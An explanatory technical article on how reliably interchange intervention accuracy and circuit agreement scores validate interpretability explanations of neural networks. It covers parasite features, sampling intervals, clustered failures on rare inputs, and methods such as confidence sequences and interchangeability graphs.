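A refinement proof also starts with a choice of mapping, but it does not matter if the mapping is contrived. It has to leave everything an outside observer can see unchanged, and the conclusion is about that visible behaviour, not the mapping. In interpretability, the alignment is part of the conclusion, because the researcher wants to know what the network computes on the way to its answer. A contrived mapping that would be harmless in a proof about a kernel can therefore make an explanation of a network worthless.

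### Restricting the maps

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this problem decades ago. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. Many philosophers came to see this as too permissive because of a series of "triviality arguments". Geiger, Harding and Icard ask instead which mappings should be admissible, and they argue that the best way to explore this is through generalisation and prediction. The experiment with unfamiliar names fits this approach, since the map that failed there had fitted its training sentences but did not carry over to other names.

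The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, often only rotations. It relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. Sutter and colleagues suggest this restriction for researchers who have reason to believe the hypothesis for the concepts they study. Their results give it some support. While one language model was learning to choose the right name, the IIA with linear maps followed its performance fairly closely, whereas the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. They admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

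More recent work shows that linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider sentences that begin "The man next to the counter" or "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so both need "is", and gender should make no difference. Suppose one direction in the activations reads −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman" but has no effect on the verb. Another direction controls the verb and reads −1, for singular, in both sentences. Now describe the two readings by their sum and their difference, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from scale:

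| | Gender | Number | Number + gender | Number − gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| Source: "woman" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Base after swapping the sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The swap has moved the number reading from −1 to 2, so the network now prefers "are". The network never uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, but the swap makes it look as if it does. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that invertible linear maps can always produce one if the inputs are separated widely enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

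Sutter and colleagues also found a case that a researcher could easily have taken for a real discovery. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that it represents whether the last digits produce a carry. If so, swapping that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to find the variable with rotations alone had failed. When Sutter and colleagues allowed one further linear step on just two dimensions, the swaps had a strong effect in the predicted direction.

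Several checks suggest that the model does not use the two dimensions the researchers found. The same separation between carry and no-carry inputs could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. Removing the two dimensions from the activations lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so Sutter and colleagues treat the small drop as strong evidence, not proof. Running the swap test on every pair of two-digit numbers would not have supplied this evidence, because a parasite feature can pass the test on every pair.

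## How precisely does a sample fix the average?

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measured on a random sample gives, at best, an interval for the mean over the distribution the pairs came from. With 1,000 independent pairs, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 93.5 to 96.3 percent for a score of 95 percent, and from 98.2 to 99.5 percent for a score of 99 percent. Both intervals are calculated for a given alignment, so the interval for a parasite feature can be as narrow as the interval for a variable the network uses.

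### Intervals for 1,000 pairs

If the swaps are independent and each succeeds with probability $\theta$, the number of successes $K$ in $n$ swaps follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

The exact interval contains every value of $\theta$ that could plausibly have led to the observed count. It excludes a value if, under that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5 percent, or the probability of a count at least as low is. For instance, if $\theta$ were 93 percent, fewer than one sample in a hundred would contain 950 or more successes, so the interval for 950 excludes 93 percent. Over many repeated samples, at least 95 percent of these intervals contain the true mean.

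Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives a cruder interval. It is the score plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is 4.3 percentage points.

| Successes in 1,000 | Exact 95 percent interval | Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 93.5 to 96.3 | 90.7 to 99.3 |
| 990 | 98.2 to 99.5 | 94.7 to 100 |
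| 1,000 | 99.6 to 100 | 95.7 to 100 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1. Its intervals are so wide near 100 percent because it doesn't use the fact that results vary little when nearly all swaps succeed. However, it also works for graded scores, to which the binomial formula doesn't apply. With either method, halving the width takes about four times as many pairs. A Hoeffding half-width of one percentage point takes about 18,400 pairs.

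Neither formula depends on the number of possible pairs, so a sample of a thousand estimates the mean about as precisely when drawn from a million pairs as when drawn from the roughly $10^{94}$ pairs of ten-token prompts.

### When no swap fails

If each swap fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent swaps all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still gives a clean record a 5 percent chance satisfies

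$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. A hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a risk of 3 percent. Likewise, a thousand swaps without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.3 percent, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million. If one swap fails, the number needed for that bound rises to about 4.7 million.

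Engineers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control program whose probability of failure must be at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. If the program handles ten inputs a second, it may fail on only about 2.8 inputs in $10^{15}$. By the rule of three, testers would need about $10^{15}$ inputs without a failure to show this.

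Even when programmers fix bugs as they find them, testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

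$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run for as long again as it already has, so even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours but wants even odds on a million essentially has to believe before the test starts that the program will run for a million. By the same reasoning, a thousand clean swaps give roughly even odds that the next thousand will also be clean.

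Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from using many copies for a long time, and it is hard to know beforehand. The remaining confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design, a record of similar products, or a proof.

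The limit is more severe for systems that will receive more inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with the same requirement but only one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A researcher with a small network can run millions of swaps, so sampling can test for a failure rate of one in a million, but not one in $10^{15}$.

Butler and Finelli argue that having three teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote does not avoid the testing it is meant to replace, because that testing is needed to establish that the versions fail independently. If they did fail independently, and each failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence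 would predict.

### What breaks the textbook interval

The intervals in the table also assume that the pairs are independent, and that researchers fixed the sample size in advance and chose the alignment without looking at the test results. Interpretability tests often don't meet these assumptions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a typical workflow as sampling a few thousand inputs and a few thousand interventions, then reporting a single number.

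*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on shared tasks, and one of its two parts scores most alignments by IIA. It reports its main results as whole-number percentages without intervals. An appendix lists the sizes of the test sets, which range from 50 to 1,188 items. The smallest set contains easy multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and several methods score 100 percent on it in their best layer. Fifty successes in 50 independent trials give an exact interval from 92.9 to 100 percent, so that score is compatible with a failure rate of 7 percent.

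Even that interval is a simplification, because the colour-question score averages over three kinds of source for the same questions. Swaps that share a base input can fail together. To see how much this matters, suppose a test uses $a$ bases with $c$ fresh sources each, which makes $ac$ pairs. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between two results with the same base. The sum of all results has $ac$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $ac(c-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $(ac)^2$ gives the variance of the average:

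$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{ac}\,\big[\,1 + (c-1)\rho\,\big].$$

The pairs count as $ac$ independent trials if $\rho$ is 0, but as only $a$ if $\rho$ is 1, because the bracket then equals $c$.

When the first hidden number is swapped in the original "and" network, $\rho$ is 11/39, or about 0.28, because the base (true, true) fails with one of the four possible sources, (false, true) fails with two, and the other two bases never fail. A test of 50 random bases with 20 random sources each has 1,000 pairs, but it is only as informative as 157 independent pairs, so its interval should be two and a half times as wide as for 1,000 independent pairs.

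The worst case is a network in which a swap's failure depends only on the base. Suppose 5 percent of bases always fail and the rest never do. A test with 50 random bases includes none of the bad ones 7.7 percent of the time, and the score on its 1,000 pairs is then perfect. With 1,000 independent pairs, the chance of a perfect score would be about 5 in $10^{23}$. Tests that reuse the same sources for every base add a similar error for the sources. The simplest remedy is to draw two new inputs for every pair. If that is impractical, one can estimate the interval by resampling whole inputs, with all their swaps, instead of individual pairs.

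Stopping when the score looks good causes a different error. If an explanation's true IIA is 90 percent, a researcher who tests exactly 40 independent pairs has a 22 percent chance of measuring 95 percent or more. That chance rises to 43 percent if the researcher also checks the score after 20 pairs and stops there if it has reached 95 percent. More checks would raise it further.

Choosing the best of many alignments has much the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If one alignment per layer, each with a true IIA of 95 percent, is tested on its own 50 independent pairs, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 92 percent. In practice the layers usually share their test pairs, which makes their results more alike and reduces the inflation. Layers also differ in their true accuracy. When Mueller and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector in the small model Qwen-2.5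 to change the position of the right answer, the mean IIA over all layers was 49 percent and the best layer reached 99. Chance can't account for a gap that large, but it can easily account for the last few points. A standard correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For 32 candidates and 1,000 pairs, this increases the Hoeffding half-width from 4.3 to 6.0 points. Researchers can also choose the layer on one set of pairs and report the score on another.

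The same separation is essential when an optimiser fits the alignment. To align the position of the right answer with the network's activations, Mueller and colleagues fitted 16 directions in activation space to about 300 training examples. In Llama, where an activation vector has 4,096 entries, this meant adjusting more than 65,000 numbers. They compute the IIA on separate data and keep a second test set private so that people who submit to the benchmark can't tune their methods to it.

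Even a valid interval applies only to the distribution the test examples were drawn from. MIB excludes every example in which the network answers the base or a source incorrectly. On one of its tasks, which asks about the country, continent and language of cities, Llama is right 66.5 percent of the time. Any interval for the IIA there would describe only the cases Llama gets right.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

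Asiaee, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, has proposed a method that deals with several of these problems. The first step is to write down what the test is supposed to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\big[\,Y(X, I)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the declared distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the declared distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is any score between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is 1 when the network and the explanation disagree and 0 when they agree, the IIA is $1 - \theta$.

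To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee replaces the confidence interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ such that

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

A researcher can check a confidence sequence after every swap and stop at any time without invalidating it. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality with a different error allowance at each sample size, $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is 3.04 percent at the first swap, 0.76 percent at the second, and so on, adding up to exactly 5 percent. The intervals are wider than they would be for a sample size fixed in advance. After 1,000 swaps, the half-width is 9.5 percentage points instead of 4.3.

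A second version, which builds on earlier work by the statisticians Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, is much tighter when the results vary little. It is based on a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a particular value of $\theta$. If that value is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so we can reject the value if the gambler gets there. Suppose the value being tested is a failure rate of 10 percent and no swap fails. Under Asiaee's limit on the size of the bets, the gambler's money grows by at most 5 percent per swap, which takes it past 20 dollars after 62 swaps. This is close to the experimental result, in which a network compared with an exact copy of itself needed 64 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 90 percent. With a sample size fixed beforehand, 29 swaps without a failure would have been enough,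 so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of swaps needed.

The method also lets researchers search for failures without distorting the average. Suppose 1 percent of the swaps under $\Pi$ are of a suspicious kind, and these are the only swaps that fail, and all of them do. A researcher spends 30 percent of the draws on the suspicious kind and makes the rest as $\Pi$ prescribes. Suspicious swaps, and therefore failures, then make up 30.7 percent of the sample. Asiaee multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability under $\Pi$ to its probability under the actual sampling rule. For the suspicious swaps the ratio is 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, which returns the expected failure rate to 1 percent. Because part of the sample always follows $\Pi$, the ratio can't get very large, and in this example it is at most 1.43.

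Asiaee first tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98 percent accuracy. The proposed explanations were smaller networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. Each test took two images and gave each retained unit a fixed probability of being swapped.

| How the smaller network was made | IIA, half the units swapped | IIA, a tenth swapped | Tests to establish 90 percent, Hoeffding | Tests to establish 90 percent, betting |
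|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units by learned linear formulas | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing units at random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The last two columns refer to the milder swaps. With half the units swapped, none of the smaller networks came near 90 percent. The network in the first row needed 252 tests with betting and 6,888 with Hoeffding to establish 95 percent with the milder swaps. The network in the second row needed 342 and 9,849.

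Asiaee also names 99 percent as a target, but the published tables stop at 95. The Hoeffding sequence could not have certified 99 percent within the budget of 10,000 tests, because even if the network passed every test, the lower limit would be 96.6 percent. The betting method would need about 600 tests without a failure. Neither method can certify a network at 99 percent if it scores 99.0 percent, because the lower limit is always below the score.

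The second experiment used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of naming the person who receives something. Asiaee tested several proposed circuits, which are subsets of the network's components said to produce a given behaviour. Instead of measuring IIA, Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the model's original preference for the right name came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads (components that carry information between words) recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 percent on average. After 2,000 prompts, the half-width was about 7 points with Hoeffding and about half a point with betting. For the 13-head circuit, 357 prompts were enough to establish a mean recovery of 95 percent with betting, but 2,000 were not enough with Hoeffding.

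Asiaee then checked the guarantee by repeating a test 500 times under each of several sampling rules, including one with a look at the results after every ten samples. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value every time. The betting sequences contained it at least as often as guaranteed. With frequent looks, for example, they contained it in 96.6 percent of runs, compared with the guaranteed 95 percent.

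Searching for failures was less useful, and neither of the two methods Asiaee tried was clearly better than ordinary random sampling at settling a question about the average. One favoured the units with the most influence on the output, and the other learned from the failures it had already found. To show that one explanation's IIA was below 70 percent, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests, compared with 201 for the sampler that favoured influential units and 118 for the one that learned from failures. Showing that another explanation's IIA was above 90 percent took medians of 1,217, 1,708 and 3,800 tests, respectively. Each median comes from only five runs, and the sampler that learned from failures was faster than ordinary sampling in three of the five runs of the first task.

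The guarantees assume that each test draws a new input independently, so they don't apply to a test that reuses the same bases. They also don't establish whether the alignment is sensible. Asiaee describes the method as a solution to the estimation problem and leaves open whether an explanation captures the network's real causal structure.

The method certifies a mean under the declared distributions, and the first row of the table shows how much that mean depends on them. The same smaller network scores 99.0 percent when a tenth of the units change and 68.9 percent when half do, and both figures can be correct to within a percentage point.

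## What does the score say about rare inputs?

An explanation can have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99 percent and still fail completely on about 0.5 percent of inputs. With an IIA of 95 percent, it can fail completely on about 2.5 percent. You can't tell from the score whether such a group of inputs exists, because the same number of failures spread evenly over all inputs would give the same IIA.

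### How large a failing group can be

Suppose a group of inputs has probability $q$, and a test draws the base and the source independently. A swap avoids the group only if both inputs come from outside it, which happens with probability $(1-q)^2$. If every swap that involves the group fails and every other swap succeeds, the loss is

$$1 - \mathrm{IIA} = 1 - (1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2 \approx 2q.$$

A loss of 1 percent gives $q = 0.50$ percent, and a loss of 5 percent gives $q = 2.53$ percent. The group can be larger if only some of its swaps fail:

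| True IIA | All swaps involving the group fail | Only swaps with a base in the group fail | Only swaps within the group fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.50% of inputs | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.53% of inputs | 5% | 22.4% |

In the problem of adding three digits, five bad inputs are enough to lower the IIA to 99 percent, because they take part in 9,975 of the million swaps. The explanation is then useless for those five inputs and perfect for swaps among the other 995. If the same number of failures were spread evenly across all inputs, the IIA would be unchanged, but the explanation would be 99 percent reliable for any input.

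The score does put a ceiling on the damage. If a share $s$ of bases each fail with at least a fraction $t$ of their sources, they lower the IIA by at least $st$, so

$$s \le \frac{1 - \mathrm{IIA}}{t}.$$

With an IIA of 99 percent, at most 2 percent of bases can fail with half or more of their sources.

These limits apply to the true IIA, which a sample only estimates. If 990 of 1,000 independent pairs succeed, the confidence interval extends down to 98.2 percent, so the failing group could make up 0.9 percent of inputs. Even a sample with no failures can miss a small group. A thousand pairs contain 2,000 randomly drawn inputs, and there is a 13.5 percent chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 0.1 percent of inputs.

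### Do failures cluster?

Language models' errors often cluster, so an even spread is a doubtful default assumption. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and tested three models on about 100,000 versions of each template. On a problem about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a recipe problem, 86 percent of Qwen2.5-Math's errors occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. In one of these, the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons.

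The clustering became stronger when each model answered a question many times and the majority answer counted. Voting removes random mistakes but keeps the ones a model makes consistently.

Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers rather than failed swaps. The closest evidence on explanations of a network's internals comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), in which Zhang, Geng and colleagues studied the prompts a network gets wrong, a group that is easy to define. They tested circuits, as Asiaee did in the second experiment. The test leaves the circuit running on a prompt, replaces the output of other components with averages from other prompts (*mean ablation*), and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. The resulting agreement rate is not an IIA, because the test compares the network with a cut-down version of itself rather than with a high-level model. But it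 is also an average over inputs, so it can hide failures in a rare group in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' main task was again naming the person who receives something. The prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" should continue with "Sara". GPT-2 Small chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They evaluated four circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts that GPT-2 Small answered correctly. Earlier researchers had assembled one circuit by hand, and search algorithms had found the other three.

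| Circuit | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Right, similar margin | Wrong, similar margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

When both groups are weighted by frequency, the hand-assembled circuit agrees with the network on a little under 99 percent of prompts. But an answer key that always gives the recipient's name would agree on 99.1 percent, more than any of the four circuits, even though it contains no information about how the network works. This task has only two possible answers, so whenever a circuit fails to reproduce one of the network's errors, it gives the correct name.

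The last two columns of the table control for how close each answer was. A network's errors tend to be close calls, in which its output only slightly favors one name over the other. Any small disturbance could reverse a close call, which might explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues could pair 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that were about equally close. With this pairing, the gap for the EAP-IG circuit shrank from 57 to about 40 percentage points, so close calls account for part of it. For the other three circuits, the gap stayed at about 80 points.

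### Restoring the missing parts

If the circuits miss the errors because they lack the components that cause them, adding those components should reproduce the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the hand-assembled circuit, each of them one attention head at one position in the prompt. The search used 42,584 training prompts, of which the network got 463 wrong. It rewarded additions that reproduced errors and penalised large extensions and loss of agreement on correct answers. The final extension has 63 additions.

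On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors, compared with 14.2 percent before it was extended. Random extensions of the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent. Biasing the circuit's output towards the wrong name, while losing as many correct answers, reproduced only 20 percent. The extended circuit therefore captures something about which prompts produce errors, and not only that some do.

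The extension gained agreement on 137 errors but lost a net 106 agreements on correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.12 percentage points. The fivefold improvement on the errors is hardly noticeable in the average.

To trace how some of the errors arise, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what the heads would have read from the word "snack". This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object affects which name GPT-2 Small predicts, although it should have no bearing on who receives it. The original circuit left out much of this influence.

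Other remedies were less successful. When the researchers gave errors half the weight in the search for an ACDC circuit, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. The 63 additions also lowered agreement on correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts it fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point that the search was supposed to allow.

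### Where the gap closes

The gap does not always appear. Zhang and colleagues also tested a four-layer network that fills in the documentation of a Python function by naming its next argument. The network is wrong on 35 percent of the test prompts, and an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 percent of its errors and 65.6 percent of its correct answers.

A small gap can also come from a circuit that is bad at both. The hand-assembled circuit for the Python task had a gap of 41 points under mean ablation. Replacing the missing components' outputs with those from another prompt, instead of an average, reduced the gap to 8 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77 to 47 percent.

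On multiple-choice science questions, close calls explain much more of the gap. One circuit for Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0 percent of its correct answers and 54.9 percent of its errors. Among correct answers that were as close as the errors, agreement was 46.7 percent, lower than on the errors themselves. For Gemma 2, the same comparison still left gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easier questions at several circuit sizes. Rarity can't fully explain the gap either. On the harder questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find Gemma's circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1 percent of the connections reproduced 80.3 percent of correct answers and 54.4 percent of errors.

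An IIA usually contains no information about inputs the network gets wrong, because tests such as MIB exclude them. They are excluded because a high-level model that always computes the right answer is bound to disagree with the network on those inputs. A high IIA therefore doesn't show whether the explanation covers the network's mistakes.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

When researchers don't know in advance which group of inputs to examine, they can try to find it from the pattern of successful and failed swaps. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) draw an *interchangeability graph*. Each point is an input, and a line joins two points if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. If lines join every pair of points in a set, the explanation is exact for swaps between any two inputs in that set. A single failed swap breaks this condition, so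 Li and colleagues look for large sets with at least 98 percent of the possible lines. Finding the largest set is computationally hard in general, so their program grows sets from the ten best-connected inputs and keeps the largest.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate a logical formula. Each input has six tokens, from which the network can determine three facts: $o_1$ and $o_2$ each state that a certain two tokens differ, and $o_3$ states that two others are the same. The correct answer is "true" if $o_1$ and $o_2$ both hold or if $o_3$ holds:

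$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3.$$

An automatic search for places in the network that hold the final answer $o_5$ found one partway through, with an IIA of about 78 percent. The graph divided the inputs into two sets by whether $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true. Swaps nearly always succeeded within each set but often failed between the two.

We would expect this if the location holds only $o_3$. When $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false for both inputs, the answer is $o_3$, so copying $o_3$ is enough. When it is true for both, the answer is "true" whatever we copy. When the inputs differ on $o_1 \wedge o_2$, the network combines the source's $o_3$ with the base's $o_1 \wedge o_2$, and the output is wrong whenever the source's $o_3$ is false. If each fact holds half the time, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true for a quarter of inputs, so three eighths of swaps pair inputs that differ on it. Half of those swaps fail,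 which gives an IIA of 81 percent, close to the measured 78.

Each input in this example works with most partners, so a list of scores for individual inputs would not show why some pairs fail. Li and colleagues then treated $o_1 \wedge o_2$ as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated $o_1$ from $o_2$. This let them distinguish the formula above from $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which gives the same answer on every input but would require different intermediate steps.

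They also tested two existing explanations of larger models. One covers how Gemma 2 2B answers prompts that list ten people filling containers, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask who filled a particular container. According to this explanation, the model finds the position of the right sentence in the list and then looks up the name there. In a graph of 512 prompts, only 24 percent of pairs were joined. The well-explained set consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one, and the explanation did poorly on the six positions in between.

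Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which set a new prompt belongs to, to check that they hadn't just picked out prompts that scored well by chance. The IIA was 90 percent on the prompts that a classifier using only position assigned to the well-explained set, and 98 percent on those assigned to it by a classifier using features of the model's activations.

The other explanation was about where Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city. Its IIA on new examples was only 14.3 percent. The graph contained one dense set of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. These two scores are weaker evidence than they look, because when both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is still "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment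 separates a few large languages but does not represent language in general.

The method finds groups that are common enough to appear in the graph. A graph of 512 inputs already requires over 260,000 swaps, but it has a 60 percent chance of entirely missing a group that makes up 0.1 percent of inputs. Li and colleagues also leave out inputs that the network answers incorrectly, so the sets can't reveal the kind of gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

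### Combining partial explanations

Once researchers know which inputs an explanation works for, they can restrict it to those inputs and look for a different one for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation is mostly right or could be completely misleading if 70 percent of swaps succeed. They address this by letting the high-level model change with the input. For example, it might add the first two numbers first for some inputs and the last two first for others. They assign inputs that no explanation fits to a *trivial model*, which specifies only that the network computes the answer somehow.

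The trivial model always passes, so a high IIA is uninformative if the trivial model covers most of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two figures. *Faithfulness* is the IIA, and *strength* is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial explanation. For each candidate explanation, they try the swaps between all pairs of inputs. A greedy procedure then assigns each explanation as many inputs as it can while keeping the IIA on those inputs at or above a chosen threshold.

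The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small after training it to evaluate logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. With the threshold at 100 percent, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 48 inputs (75 percent) and another covered 56 (88 percent). At a threshold of 80 percent, every explanation covered all 64 inputs, whether or not it was part of a combination, so the lower threshold hid the differences between good and bad explanations. They found a similar pattern in a network that adds three numbers from 1 to 10.

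A result at the 100 percent threshold means that every swap within a named set of inputs was tested and the explanation held for all of them. This is a narrower claim than "the explanation is 90 percent accurate", but it identifies the inputs for which one can rely on the explanation.

### Testing groups separately

For tasks with too many inputs to list, the simplest improvement is a stratified test, which samples each group separately. Suppose a suspicious group makes up 0.5 percent of inputs. About one random pair in a hundred involves it, so a test needs about 30,000 random pairs to include 300 that do. A stratified test can draw those 300 pairs directly. If none of them fails, the rule of three bounds the failure rate for such pairs at about 1 percent. The overall IIA can still be computed by averaging the separate scores, weighted by how common each kind of pair is.

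For circuits, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately, with the number of prompts in each group, at several circuit sizes. This approach is limited because somebody has to think of each group. A tester might think of separating right answers from wrong ones, but hardly anyone would think of testing the fraction 2/7 separately.

Kim and colleagues use a program to find such groups. It first samples all values in a template equally often. It then raises the probability of values that occurred in failures and samples again, repeating this step several times. Finally, it corrects for the uneven sampling by reweighting each result, as in Asiaee's method. In the best case, the program needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. The estimates also separated models that look the same on ordinary benchmarks.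 On one template, two models with over 99.9 percent accuracy had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent.

The reweighted estimate is unbiased only if the program can still draw every input that might fail, so Kim and colleagues always mix in some uniform sampling. The program also needs failures to learn from, and it leaves the probabilities unchanged after a round without any. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure.

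### Estimating what no sample contains

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of events that would almost certainly not appear in an ordinary sample. The work described so far deals with rare outputs on ordinary inputs, not failed swaps, but a failed swap also has a probability, and much of the reasoning applies to it too.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study *low probability estimation*, the task of estimating how often a network's output has some property when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each would output a particular token next. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model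 only $2^{16}$ (65,536) times.

*Importance sampling* and *activation extrapolation* are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, samples more of them, and reweights the results. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any such input. Its more successful version records the model's final activations on $n$ random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the token and the other containing the rest. Combining every first part with every second part gives $n^2$ artificial activations, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, and one can count how many would produce the token.

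This count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, but the method chooses them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Importance sampling gave better estimates in the experiments, but Wu and Hilton point out that it can't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

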